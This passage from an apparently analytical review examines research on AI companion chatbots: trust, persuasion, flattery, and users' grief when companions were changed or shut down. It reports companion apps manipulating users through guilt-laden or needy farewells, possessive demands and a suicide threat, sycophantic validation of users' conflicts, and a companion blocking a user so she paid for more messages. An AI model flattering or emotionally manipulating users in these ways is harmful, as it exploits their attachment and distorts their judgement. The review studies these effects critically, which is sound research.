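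The study also offers little evidence about whether a chatbot can share the load. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps regulate emotion, was more active with the interactive characters, whereas in the 2006 experiment it was less active with a husband than with a stranger. These results aren't comparable, because the students were remembering a conversation while the participants in the 2006 experiment were waiting for a shock. The difference therefore doesn't show that the chatbot made the students work harder. The students had also met the characters as part of the study, so none of them was thinking about a companion she had relied on for months.

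Jin and colleagues could have tested the blurring interpretation by also giving the students the me/not-me task or the memory test. The interpretation would be much more convincing if the students whose supramarginal activity fell most had also confused the character's traits with their own.

### A threat experiment with the user's own companion

To test whether a chatbot shares its user's load, researchers could adapt the hand-holding experiment. They would recruit people who had talked to the same companion for at least six months and who each had a close friend willing to take part. The friend would send messages instead of holding the participant's hand, since a chatbot can't hold hands. Before each set of signals, the participant would receive a few short messages from the companion, an unfamiliar chatbot or the friend, or no messages.

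Each source would need to send the same words, or people might be calmer because one source wrote better messages. The experiment would test whether "I'm here, you'll be fine" helps more when it comes from a companion the person knows. If the familiar and unfamiliar chatbots worked equally well, the comfort would come from the words or the distraction. If the familiar chatbot worked better than the unfamiliar one and nearly as well as the friend, users' brains would seem to respond to it as they do to a person they can count on.

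Researchers could separate comfort from practical help by letting the chatbot stop the shocks at the participant's request in only half of the sessions. Participants would know which kind of session they were in. If they were calmer only when the chatbot could stop the shocks, they would be responding to what it could do for them. If they were just as calm when it couldn't, the feeling of support would be enough to calm them.

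The experiment should measure heart rate, sweating and stress hormones as well as brain activity, and record how people say they feel. It should have far more than 16 participants. The 2017 study's 110 is a better guide, though even that may be too few to detect a small difference between two chatbots.

To test the prediction about absence, the researchers could tell some users shortly before the session that their companion was temporarily offline. If those users reacted more strongly to the threat than users who had never expected to have the companion there, that would suggest they had been counting on its help. Annoyance could also explain a stronger reaction, so a comparison group should lose something else they were looking forward to, such as music.

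A better study still would test people before they start using a companion and again some months later. *Soothing the Threatened Brain* used a similar design, scanning women under threat of shock before and after couples therapy. With companion users, this design would show whether a chatbot becomes more calming as its user gets to know it, or whether people who are easily calmed by conversation are more likely to keep using it.

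The experiment on threats to a friend would be harder to adapt, because researchers cannot give a chatbot an electric shock. They could threaten to delete its memories of the user, but the user would lose something too, so a strong reaction would not show that he had come to treat a threat to the chatbot as a threat to himself.

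## Whether overlap makes users more trusting and easier to influence

People tend to blame their own mistakes on tiredness or bad luck, but call the same mistakes careless in a stranger. They also check their own thoughts less than they check what others tell them, and get defensive when someone criticises something they regard as theirs. Users who have included a chatbot in the self might treat it the same way, excusing its errors, accepting its suggestions as if they were their own ideas, and arguing with anyone who warns them about it.

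Suppose a chatbot named Juno suggests to Anders that his estranged brother has always been jealous of him. Anders may ask how Juno could know this if he thinks of it as Juno's opinion, but he has no reason to ask once he can't remember whether the idea was Juno's or his own.

### How well human relationships support the argument

Psychologists have long found that happy spouses blame each other's lapses on circumstances more than on character. But people make excuses for anyone they love, so this doesn't show that a spouse has become part of the self. The experiment in which people divided money more evenly with a friend has the same weakness.

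The memory experiments by Mashek and colleagues make it more plausible that overlap would make people less wary. A woman who misremembers whether she rated herself or her friend as stubborn could also misremember which of them first held an opinion. But those experiments tested traits, and nobody in them was trying to persuade anyone. Myers's finding that people shift their beliefs toward those of people they feel close to is more relevant, but it comes from a single experiment and concerns felt closeness, not confusion between self and other.

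The 2012 experiments on threatened brands are the most relevant evidence on whether people defend what is theirs. They support the idea only in part, because people with high implicit self-esteem did not defend the brand.

Overlap could also make a chatbot less persuasive in one respect. People give weight to a second opinion because it comes from somebody else. If Anders tells himself that even his chatbot, Juno, thinks his brother is jealous, he is treating Juno's view as independent support for his own. But if he experiences Juno's view as his own thought, he can't count it as confirmation, though he may accept it without checking.

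### Competence trust and emotional trust

A user who trusts a chatbot's competence believes its answers are good enough to act on. A user who trusts it emotionally is willing to be open with it and feels that it is on his side. A user can easily have one kind of trust without the other, for example by confiding in a chatbot that he would never ask about his taxes.

Manoli and colleagues measured both competence trust and emotional trust in their survey of heavy users. Competence trust included being willing to take the chatbot's advice about school and work, and emotional trust included being willing to admit one's worst mistakes to it. Replika users scored far higher than ChatGPT users on emotional trust (5.74 against 4.03) but about the same on competence trust (4.56 against 4.49). Replika users also chose circles that overlapped more to show how connected they were to the chatbot (4.87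 against 3.47).

Replika users, the group with more overlap, had much more emotional trust in their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, but no more competence trust. This counts somewhat against the idea that overlap makes people believe a chatbot about everything. But ChatGPT is probably the better adviser on school and work, and if Replika users rate a weaker adviser just as highly, they may be showing the leniency that the argument predicts. Replika users were also more positive about AI in general and rated their own knowledge of it lower, so comparing users of the same chatbot who report different amounts of overlap would be more informative.

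In the interviews, trusting ChatGPT's answers sometimes led to confiding in it. One man began asking it for medical information after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and later came to confide in it. A manager asked it about things he was "too embarrassed to admit" he didn't know at work, which required him to trust both its answers and its discretion. Many other ChatGPT users resisted using it for emotional support, some because they feared becoming dependent.

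Ordinary use can also change whom people want to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6%, and the preference for discussing them with a human fell by 10.3%. These preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics. They are stated preferences about where to take a problem, and they don't measure what people would believe about it afterwards.

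Trust may also come before closeness. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that, in the same experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more emotionally dependent on it. If trusting people are more likely to grow close to chatbots, trust and overlap will be correlated in surveys even if overlap doesn't increase trust.

A chatbot can gain trust simply by taking the user's side. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "a very smart thing to do". She said she came to trust it more and to ask for its judgement more often. Another woman turned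 to her companion because it would tell her that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. This support could have appealed to both women even if neither saw the companion as part of herself.

### Agreement makes a chatbot seem more persuasive than it is

An experiment shows how much agreement matters to trust, and that trust and influence do not always increase together. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic with GPT-5, such as space exploration, higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a motion, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. They measured participants' extroversion before the discussion, and their opinions before and after it.

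Participants who favoured the motion more strongly beforehand had more trust in a model that argued for it (a correlation of .29) and less in one that argued against it (−.24). Ratings of the model's competence, warmth and persuasiveness followed the same pattern. Participants also felt more similar to a model that shared their opinion.

Matching participants' personality had little effect, and that effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, while everyone trusted the extroverted model about equally. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. This result fits Myers's finding that sharing traits with a friend is largely separate from feeling close to them. A company would gain more trust by having its chatbot share users' opinions than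 by having it share their temperament.

Eder and colleagues found that participants changed their opinions more after talking with a model that disagreed with them, although they had rated it as less persuasive. This is partly because a model that shares a person's opinion has less to change. The researchers doubt that the limits of the rating scale explain the difference, since only 3% of participants had started at the end of it.

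Regression to the mean is another explanation, and it is harder to dismiss. People whose first answers are extreme partly by chance will tend to give more moderate answers the second time, whatever happens in between. In this experiment, that would look like movement toward a model that disagreed with them and away from one that agreed. A comparison group that answered the questions twice without talking to a model would have shown how much of the change came from this effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to use ratings of persuasiveness or trust as a substitute for measuring whether people changed their minds.

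### Flattery and warning labels

A flattering model agrees with its users and approves of what they do, even when they are wrong. Earlier experiments found that people trusted such a model more than one that didn't flatter them, and that they were less willing to make peace after discussing a quarrel with it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning would reduce these effects. The 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified.

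Participants saw either no label or one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing. The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but didn't reliably make participants less sure that they had been in the right or more willing to repair the conflict.

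Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a warning can change how people see a chatbot without changing its influence on them. They suggest that the influence may depend on people feeling understood and cared for, which none of the labels reduced. That would fit the overlap argument, because users could distrust a chatbot on reflection and still absorb what it tells them.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, however. The explicit labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, though chance could explain differences that small. The confidence intervals extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so they include effects larger than the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. An effect of about 0.09 is also roughly what we should expect if trust does make people easier to influence. If lowering trust by one standard deviation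 lowered belief by half a standard deviation, a fall in trust of 0.18 would lower belief by 0.09. The labels may have failed because they barely reduced trust, and a stronger warning might have done more.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed opinions with a chatbot that had an objective persona, an ordinary one or one of two flattering ones. They rated the objective persona lowest for respect, at 3.66 on average, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering. How often people changed their opinion didn't differ detectably between the personas, but those who talked with the objective persona moved further toward disagreeing with the statement under discussion than those who talked with the ordinary one. A flattering chatbot may therefore influence people mainly by leaving their opinions unchanged.

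For companion users, the effect of flattery on how they see other people may matter more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments in which talking with a flattering model lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Someone who gets used to effortless approval may find his friends disappointing by comparison. That comparison requires him to see the chatbot as another conversation partner, which is different from counting it as part of himself.

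### Warm and familiar chatbots

If people believe those they feel close to, a warm chatbot that knows something about them should be more persuasive than a cold one that doesn't. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 British adults. Participants read about a fictional city that needed flood barriers, where experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked with an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

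The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. With half the participants it was warm, meaning that it greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis. It also explained its points to half the participants with analogies drawn from their job, studies or hobbies. These two groups overlapped, so some participants got both features and some got neither.

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personal analogies alone made it about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts. An assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. People may have seen the praise or analogies as attempts to persuade them, or the extra words may have diluted the arguments. When Yazan and colleagues controlled for the answers' length and readability, neither feature alone had a significant effect.

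A chatbot can evidently influence people a great deal without having a relationship with them. In every version of the experiment, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. The assistant's manner had no detectable effect on the participants' decisions.

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether trust explained the effects. People who trusted the assistant's competence more lost more confidence in the experts, while those with more emotional trust in it lost less. This doesn't show that emotional trust protects people from persuasion, because the two kinds of trust were closely correlated, and measures that similar can easily end up with opposite signs when analyzed together. The researchers also measured trust after participants had made their decisions, so people may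 have trusted the assistant because it had convinced them. Neither warmth nor personal analogies noticeably changed trust, so trust could not have explained their effects.

These participants had just met the assistant, and the typical participant spent only about 12 minutes on the whole study. A few emojis in that time are a poor substitute for a year of evening conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner increased attachment over four weeks. We would need a persuasion experiment at least that long to learn much about companion users.

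A chatbot's warmth can also mislead users without making them more trusting. Yazan and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate and more likely to flatter. Users of such a model could end up with more false beliefs because they read more false statements.

### Guilt and neediness when users say goodbye

Companion apps sometimes try to influence whether users stop chatting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and the researchers examined the companion's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

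In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so companions built on language models don't have to manipulate users. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer if the user left, hinted at something they would miss, or described a physical attempt to stop them.

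The researchers tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After saying goodbye, participants received either a neutral or a manipulative farewell. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages.

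| Companion's reply to goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs him | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

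Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. But the neediest reply was the least effective, and people who read it were much more willing to quit the app. The hint worked best because it made people curious, and it put nobody off. Some of the other replies worked because they made people angry, and they stayed to tell the companion off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why anyone stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

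In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a growing relationship. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the needy reply. De Freitas has since predicted that such tactics will work better on people who are more attached to the chatbot, because leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. Nobody in these experiments had an established companion, so the prediction remains untested.

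The accounts Chen and Hiniker collected suggest he may be right. One man told his companion he was tired of studying, and it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. A woman said her companion demanded to know every morning whether she really loved it, and that she "kept swearing" she did but couldn't convince it. Another woman decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. A companion that had become possessive threatened to kill itself when a fourth user tried to break up with it.

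These cases come from 16 people, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their relationships online. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) drew on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Here too, people described feeling guilty and obligated toward chatbots they knew were artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so we can't tell from these posts how common such feelings are.

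Overlap is also an odd explanation for guilt. To feel guilty about leaving a companion, a user has to think of it as someone else, with needs that conflict with his own. If needy farewells work on devoted users, that would be good evidence of attachment and of the wish to care for another, but little evidence that the companion had become part of them.

### What would show that overlap carries the influence

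An experiment could find that closer users are easier to persuade without showing that overlap is the reason. People who grow close to a chatbot also tend to like it more and think better of its abilities, and either could make them more likely to believe it. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much overlap, liking and perceived ability each contribute to the effect.

Overlap can explain why closeness makes users easier to influence only if closeness increases overlap. A second condition, which is much harder to meet, is that greater overlap predicts a greater change in belief among people who like the chatbot equally and think it equally competent.

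In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly give people either a companion that invites closeness or a plain one. Two months later, both companions make the same case for a claim users have no settled opinion about. Users of the closer companion move 6 points further toward the claim on a scale from 0 to 100. The closer companion has also raised overlap by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, liking by 1.2 and perceived competence by 0.3.

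Suppose the researchers first analyze overlap alone and find that each extra point goes with 3 more points of belief change. Overlap then appears to account for 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 of the 6 points. But when they add liking and competence to the analysis, they get the invented results below.

| Possible route | Increase caused by the closer companion | Belief change per point, with the other routes held constant | Share of the 6-point effect |
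|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Liking | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Perceived competence | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Anything else | – | – | 1.2 |

Overlap now accounts for only 0.6 points of belief change. It had looked important because people who felt more overlap also liked the companion more. The argument from overlap would have real support if the analysis had instead given 2.5 points of belief change for each point of overlap and 0.5 for each point of liking. Overlap would then have accounted for 3.75 points and liking for 0.6.

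The circles on the IOS scale would be a poor measure of overlap in such a study. Gächter and colleagues found a correlation of .79 between the circles and a scale of love, which means the two measures share about 62% of their variation. Holding love constant would therefore remove most of the variation in the IOS scores. The me/not-me task would be better because it doesn't ask people how they feel, but it is noisy enough that the study would need many participants.

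Even then the result would be uncertain, because the researchers assigned the companions, not the overlap. Easily influenced people may be quicker both to take on a companion's traits and to accept its claims. Measuring overlap before the companion tries to persuade anyone would at least rule out persuasion as the cause of the overlap.

None of the chatbot studies discussed here has tested the whole chain from overlap to trust to influence, though researchers have tested parts of similar chains. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion and tested whether trust explained it, but didn't measure overlap. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed users for a month and tested what led to attachment and dependence, but not whether their beliefs changed. Participants' feelings about their own companion strongly predicted their feelings about a generic chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship.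 So some people respond warmly to chatbots in general, and researchers using a survey could mistake that tendency for the effect of one close relationship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to use Replika for three weeks, and proposed that seeing the chatbot as humanlike would explain its effects on their relationships with other people. Myers's experiment on belief change still comes closest to testing the whole chain, but it was about people rather than chatbots.

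### Trusting the persona and not the company

The users closest to a chatbot are often aware of its faults, which we wouldn't expect if overlap made people uncritical. A retired social scientist who kept a diary with his Replika told Manoli and colleagues that an AI partner was dangerous because it removed negotiation from a relationship. "Everything about her echoes everything from you," he said. A woman who had fallen in love with her Replika asked whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it shouldn't recommend that she delete the app.

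Her doubts didn't protect her much. When the Replika answered that it wanted to go on holiday for a week or two, she was heartbroken and begged it to forgive her. Later she erased the conversation from its memory. The companion could still upset her badly, even though she had more power over it than anyone has over a human partner.

Other users blame a companion's faults on its programming or platform. One woman had nightmares for days after a role-play with her Replika turned to sexualised violence. She decided that when Replikas said hurtful things it was "not them" but "programming they don't control". A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still felt that the companion might need her in order to feel alive.

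*Large Language Lovers* (2026) surveyed people in close relationships with chatbots about this tension between the companion and the platform. Respondents described how they steer their companions, keep them consistent and recover them when something outside the relationship interferes. A company may find it hard to influence such users openly, and some have protested when it changed a model.

Users' suspicion of the company could strengthen their trust in the persona. If a user credits the companion with everything kind it says and blames the company for everything cruel, no reply will count against the companion. People are similarly lenient with themselves, but also with a friend who was drunk, so we can't infer from this leniency whether the companion has become part of the user's self-concept.

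The separation between companion and company exists only in the user's mind, since the company runs the model that writes all the companion's replies. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion that would respond angrily during arguments and block her. She quickly used up her free messages for the day winning it back, and then she had to pay for more.

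## What happened when companions were changed or withdrawn

Companies have often changed companion chatbots or shut them down since 2023, and many users have described the result as a death or a breakup. These events work a little like experiments, because the users did not choose when the relationship would end. But researchers have mostly had to rely on what people posted online soon afterwards. These posts can show that some users were badly upset, but they are much less useful for estimating how many were, or for how long.

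### The main cases

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Most of the research is about a handful of them.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject", as De Freitas and colleagues recount. Users wrote of rejection and heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to their original companions. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app, according to Boles.

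Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in September 2023. Its users found out only a week before they lost their companions, as Al-Sibai reported in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In January 2026, it gave users two weeks' notice that it would permanently retire the model on 13 February. The Guardian found many users in mourning as the date approached.

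Between those two dates, Character.AI, under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November 2025. It first limited teenagers to two hours a day and then ended their access. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, expect more such endings as regulators require companies to protect vulnerable users.

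That has since happened in China on a much larger scale. Rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". The same day, two of the country's biggest assistants, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, withdrew the features that let users create and talk to their own characters, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Qwen ended its feature at once. Doubao gave users until 15 October, the date set for permanently deleting their characters, to move them to a sister app, Maoxiang. Doubao already hosted more than eight million characters in May 2024, though many were probably not companions. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its companion feature two weeks before the rules took effect, according to the newsletter *Loving Something Unsupervised*.

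The Chinese rules create a dilemma for regulators, because a rule that prevents new users from becoming dependent also takes the companion away from people who already are. One user told Sixth Tone that she had talked to her character for more than five hours a day, so she was the sort of person the rules were meant to protect. Doubao gave dependent users three months to adjust, while Qwen gave them no time.

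### What users said they had lost

*Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) is the closest study of a complete shutdown, that of the companion app Soulmate. In the days before and after the app closed, 58 users answered open-ended questions about the loss, what they had decided to do and how they were coping. Most described the experience as complicated, both emotionally and technologically, and compared it to a death or called it one. Some said they had lost a close friend or the love of their life. Others were much less affected, and a few said they were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

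Users often worked with their companion to decide what to do. Most tried to save its persona so they could recreate it on another platform. These users seem to have thought of the companion as a character that could run on different software. Others thought of it as inseparable from Soulmate, so for them the closure meant losing the companion permanently.

Banks questioned some people while the companion still existed, so their accounts don't depend on memories of a relationship that had already ended. But people who were barely bothered by the closure had little reason to answer questions about it. The study is good evidence of the forms grief can take, but not of the share of Soulmate's users who grieved.

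The #Keep4o campaign produced many more accounts, and they are harder to interpret. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. These figures include the 6% that expressed both. Well over half of the posts fit none of the study's ten categories.

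Some users who posted about attachment described specifically what they had lost. One, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." ChatGPT still had the same interface, and the user could still type Rui's name into it, but didn't accept the new model as the same individual. Another user regretted not having a chance to say goodbye.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, so 27% of posts does not mean 27% of protesters, let alone of ChatGPT users. The posters were also trying to persuade OpenAI to bring a model back, and describing the loss of a friend makes a stronger case than saying they preferred the old writing style. Lai acknowledges that users may have exaggerated their grief for effect. The grief may still be sincere, but what people say when they have nothing to gain by it deserves more weight.

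Anger about losing control also seems distinct from grief. Of the posts that complained about a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that complained about choice were not detectably more likely to use the language of friendship, grief or betrayal. Some of the uproar probably came from customers who resented the company for taking away an option but had not been close to the model.

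A larger analysis also suggests that treating every post in the campaign as an expression of loss would greatly overestimate how much grief there was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 of the posts by theme. About 15% concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Another 11% were about the campaign itself, and 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

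Lai found few posts about moving a companion to another service, although most of the Soulmate users had tried to do so. Lai attributes this to GPT-4o users seeing their companion as bound to that model and therefore impossible to move. A simpler possibility is that they still hoped OpenAI would reverse its decision, as it soon did, whereas the Soulmate app was about to disappear. By February 2026, GPT-4o's retirement was final, and the Guardian reported that users could recreate a companion's memories and quirks on other models such as Claude. The users it described still felt that nothing compared to the original.

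Attachment can also make it harder for a company to withdraw a model, even with good reason. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed it within days. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", and one researcher warned that a model built to be emotionally attuned could lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that a high share of Japanese posts about the change expressed attachment. It adds that companies may keep older models running to avoid a backlash, even ones with known safety problems.

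The accounts from China are fewer but more detailed. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had spent most of two years talking to a version of Scaramouche, a video game character. She said he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt and made her realise that she was "also a worthy person". When Doubao deleted the character, it felt to her like a breakup. If the conversations did convince her of her worth, they changed how she saw herself, and she could keep that belief after the deletion.

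Another user, Chen, had modelled a character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The character was more attentive than he had been, and she came to value it more than her memories of him. After the shutdown she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform, but neither replacement felt the same. She also said that her use had become an addiction and had kept her from moving on. Losing the character may therefore have harmed her in the short term and helped her later, but nobody has followed users like her long enough to find out.

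### Reddit posts before and after an update

In *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each company's update with the 30 days after it. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss became more common on both. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

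The larger rise for Replika makes sense for an app that people use for intimate relationships. But the updates also differed. Replika removed a feature without warning and took seven weeks to restore it, while OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance and brought GPT-4o back within days. The ChatGPT figure therefore includes several weeks when paying users could use the old model again.

Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika forums and 15% of those on ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". These percentages cover only posts about loss. In their 2024 preprint, De Freitas and colleagues searched a broader set of 12,793 Replika posts for phrases about mental health problems. They found 4 such posts before the update (0.13%) and 63 after it (0.65%), so the rate rose fivefold but stayed below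 1%. Over the same period, posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321.

The preprint also tested whether Replika's forums might have become more negative even without the update. The researchers calculated the daily share of negative and positive posts for about a month on either side of it. They repeated this for the same dates in 2022 and for another Replika update, "Ask Replika", in June 2023.

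| Period | Change in share of negative posts | Change in share of positive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of erotic roleplay, February 2023 | +11 points | −9 points |
| Same dates in 2022 | −1 point | +4 points |
| "Ask Replika" update, June 2023 | −4 points | +3 points |

The comparison with 2022 makes it unlikely that the change was seasonal, with lonely people posting gloomier things around Valentine's Day. The comparison with "Ask Replika" shows that users don't complain about every update. Together, the comparisons are good evidence that the removal of erotic roleplay, or the publicity around it, caused the change in mood.

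The figures in the table don't show that individual users became unhappier by those amounts, because the number of posts per day quadrupled after the update, from 93 to 374, and a different mix of people was probably posting. Suppose 100 contented users each post once a week and 20 easily upset users post only when something goes wrong. A bad update will make the forum much more negative even if the contented users don't mind it. Researchers could check this by following only people who posted both before and after the update.

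The size of the rise also depends on how researchers classify posts. The preprint's daily averages imply that about 25% of Replika posts were already negative before the update, compared with 13% in the published study. In both analyses the share after the update was about 38%, so the increase was about 13 percentage points in the preprint and 25 in the published study.

Computer classification also often mislabels individual posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 linked it to losing the Replika entirely. They also read 100 posts selected as relating to serious mental health problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned the writer struggling with such problems, and 24 connected them with the loss of the companion. Even "joyful" posts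 increased after the update, largely because users were joking about their Replikas' odd behaviour, sharing ways around the filter or remembering better times.

Some people said plainly that losing their Replika had damaged their mental health, but fewer than a count of related words in posts would suggest. A post also can't establish a diagnosis, since someone who writes "I'm so depressed about this" may have a depressive illness or may just be upset that evening. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on the loss of AI companions, notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on them as a clinical disorder.

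It is also unclear how long the distress lasted. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship scientists, reports that the negativity on Replika's forums persisted for close to a month. But the preprint's data stop at the end of February 2023, less than four weeks after the update. The forums were still more negative then than before the update, so the month is a minimum.

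### Mourning and disappointment

People complain when a company spoils any product they like, so De Freitas and colleagues tested whether losing a companion is different. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing seven things: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, car, voice assistant and game character. Participants imagined that each had ceased to exist and that they could never interact with it again.

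Participants first rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, and then how much they agreed that they would mourn the loss and that their lives would have less meaning. The researchers asked about disappointment first because people who have no other way to express annoyance may do so by agreeing that they would mourn.

On a scale from 0 to 100, anticipated mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a brand. Replika scored higher than everything except the pet. But its disappointment score of 75 was almost the same as a favourite app's, and its differences from a car and a game character were not statistically significant either.

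Participants expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app, but to be about as disappointed by losing one as the other. If the mourning scores only reflected how much people valued their Replika, expected disappointment should have been higher for the Replika too. Participants seem to have distinguished between losing something useful or enjoyable and losing something more like a companion. This fits the same team's finding that Replika users rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer than those with apps and brands.

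I trust that contrast more than the scores themselves. An average of 47 for mourning a brand is surprisingly high, which suggests that many participants used the word loosely or tended to agree with any survey statement. If so, a score of 64 for Replika does not mean that the typical user would grieve as people do for a friend. But as with the closeness ratings, a habit of agreeing can't explain the differences between targets.

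Replika may also have scored higher on mourning than the car or the brand partly because participants interacted with it more often. Frequency of interaction accounted for 17% of the variation in mourning, and the kind of thing being mourned accounted for 6%. The kind of thing still mattered after the researchers adjusted for frequency, but they did not make this adjustment when comparing Replika directly with each of the other targets.

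The larger problem is that nobody in this survey had lost anything. People can overestimate or underestimate how they would react to a loss. A user may expect to be devastated and then find a replacement within a week, or may think of the chatbot as a bit of fun and then miss it badly. The Reddit posts come from people reacting to a real change, but they are little evidence of how users who didn't post felt. The survey has answers from everyone who took part, but only about an imagined loss. It is some reassurance that both point the same way, although both drew on members of online communities about Replika.

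### Comparing thirty changes

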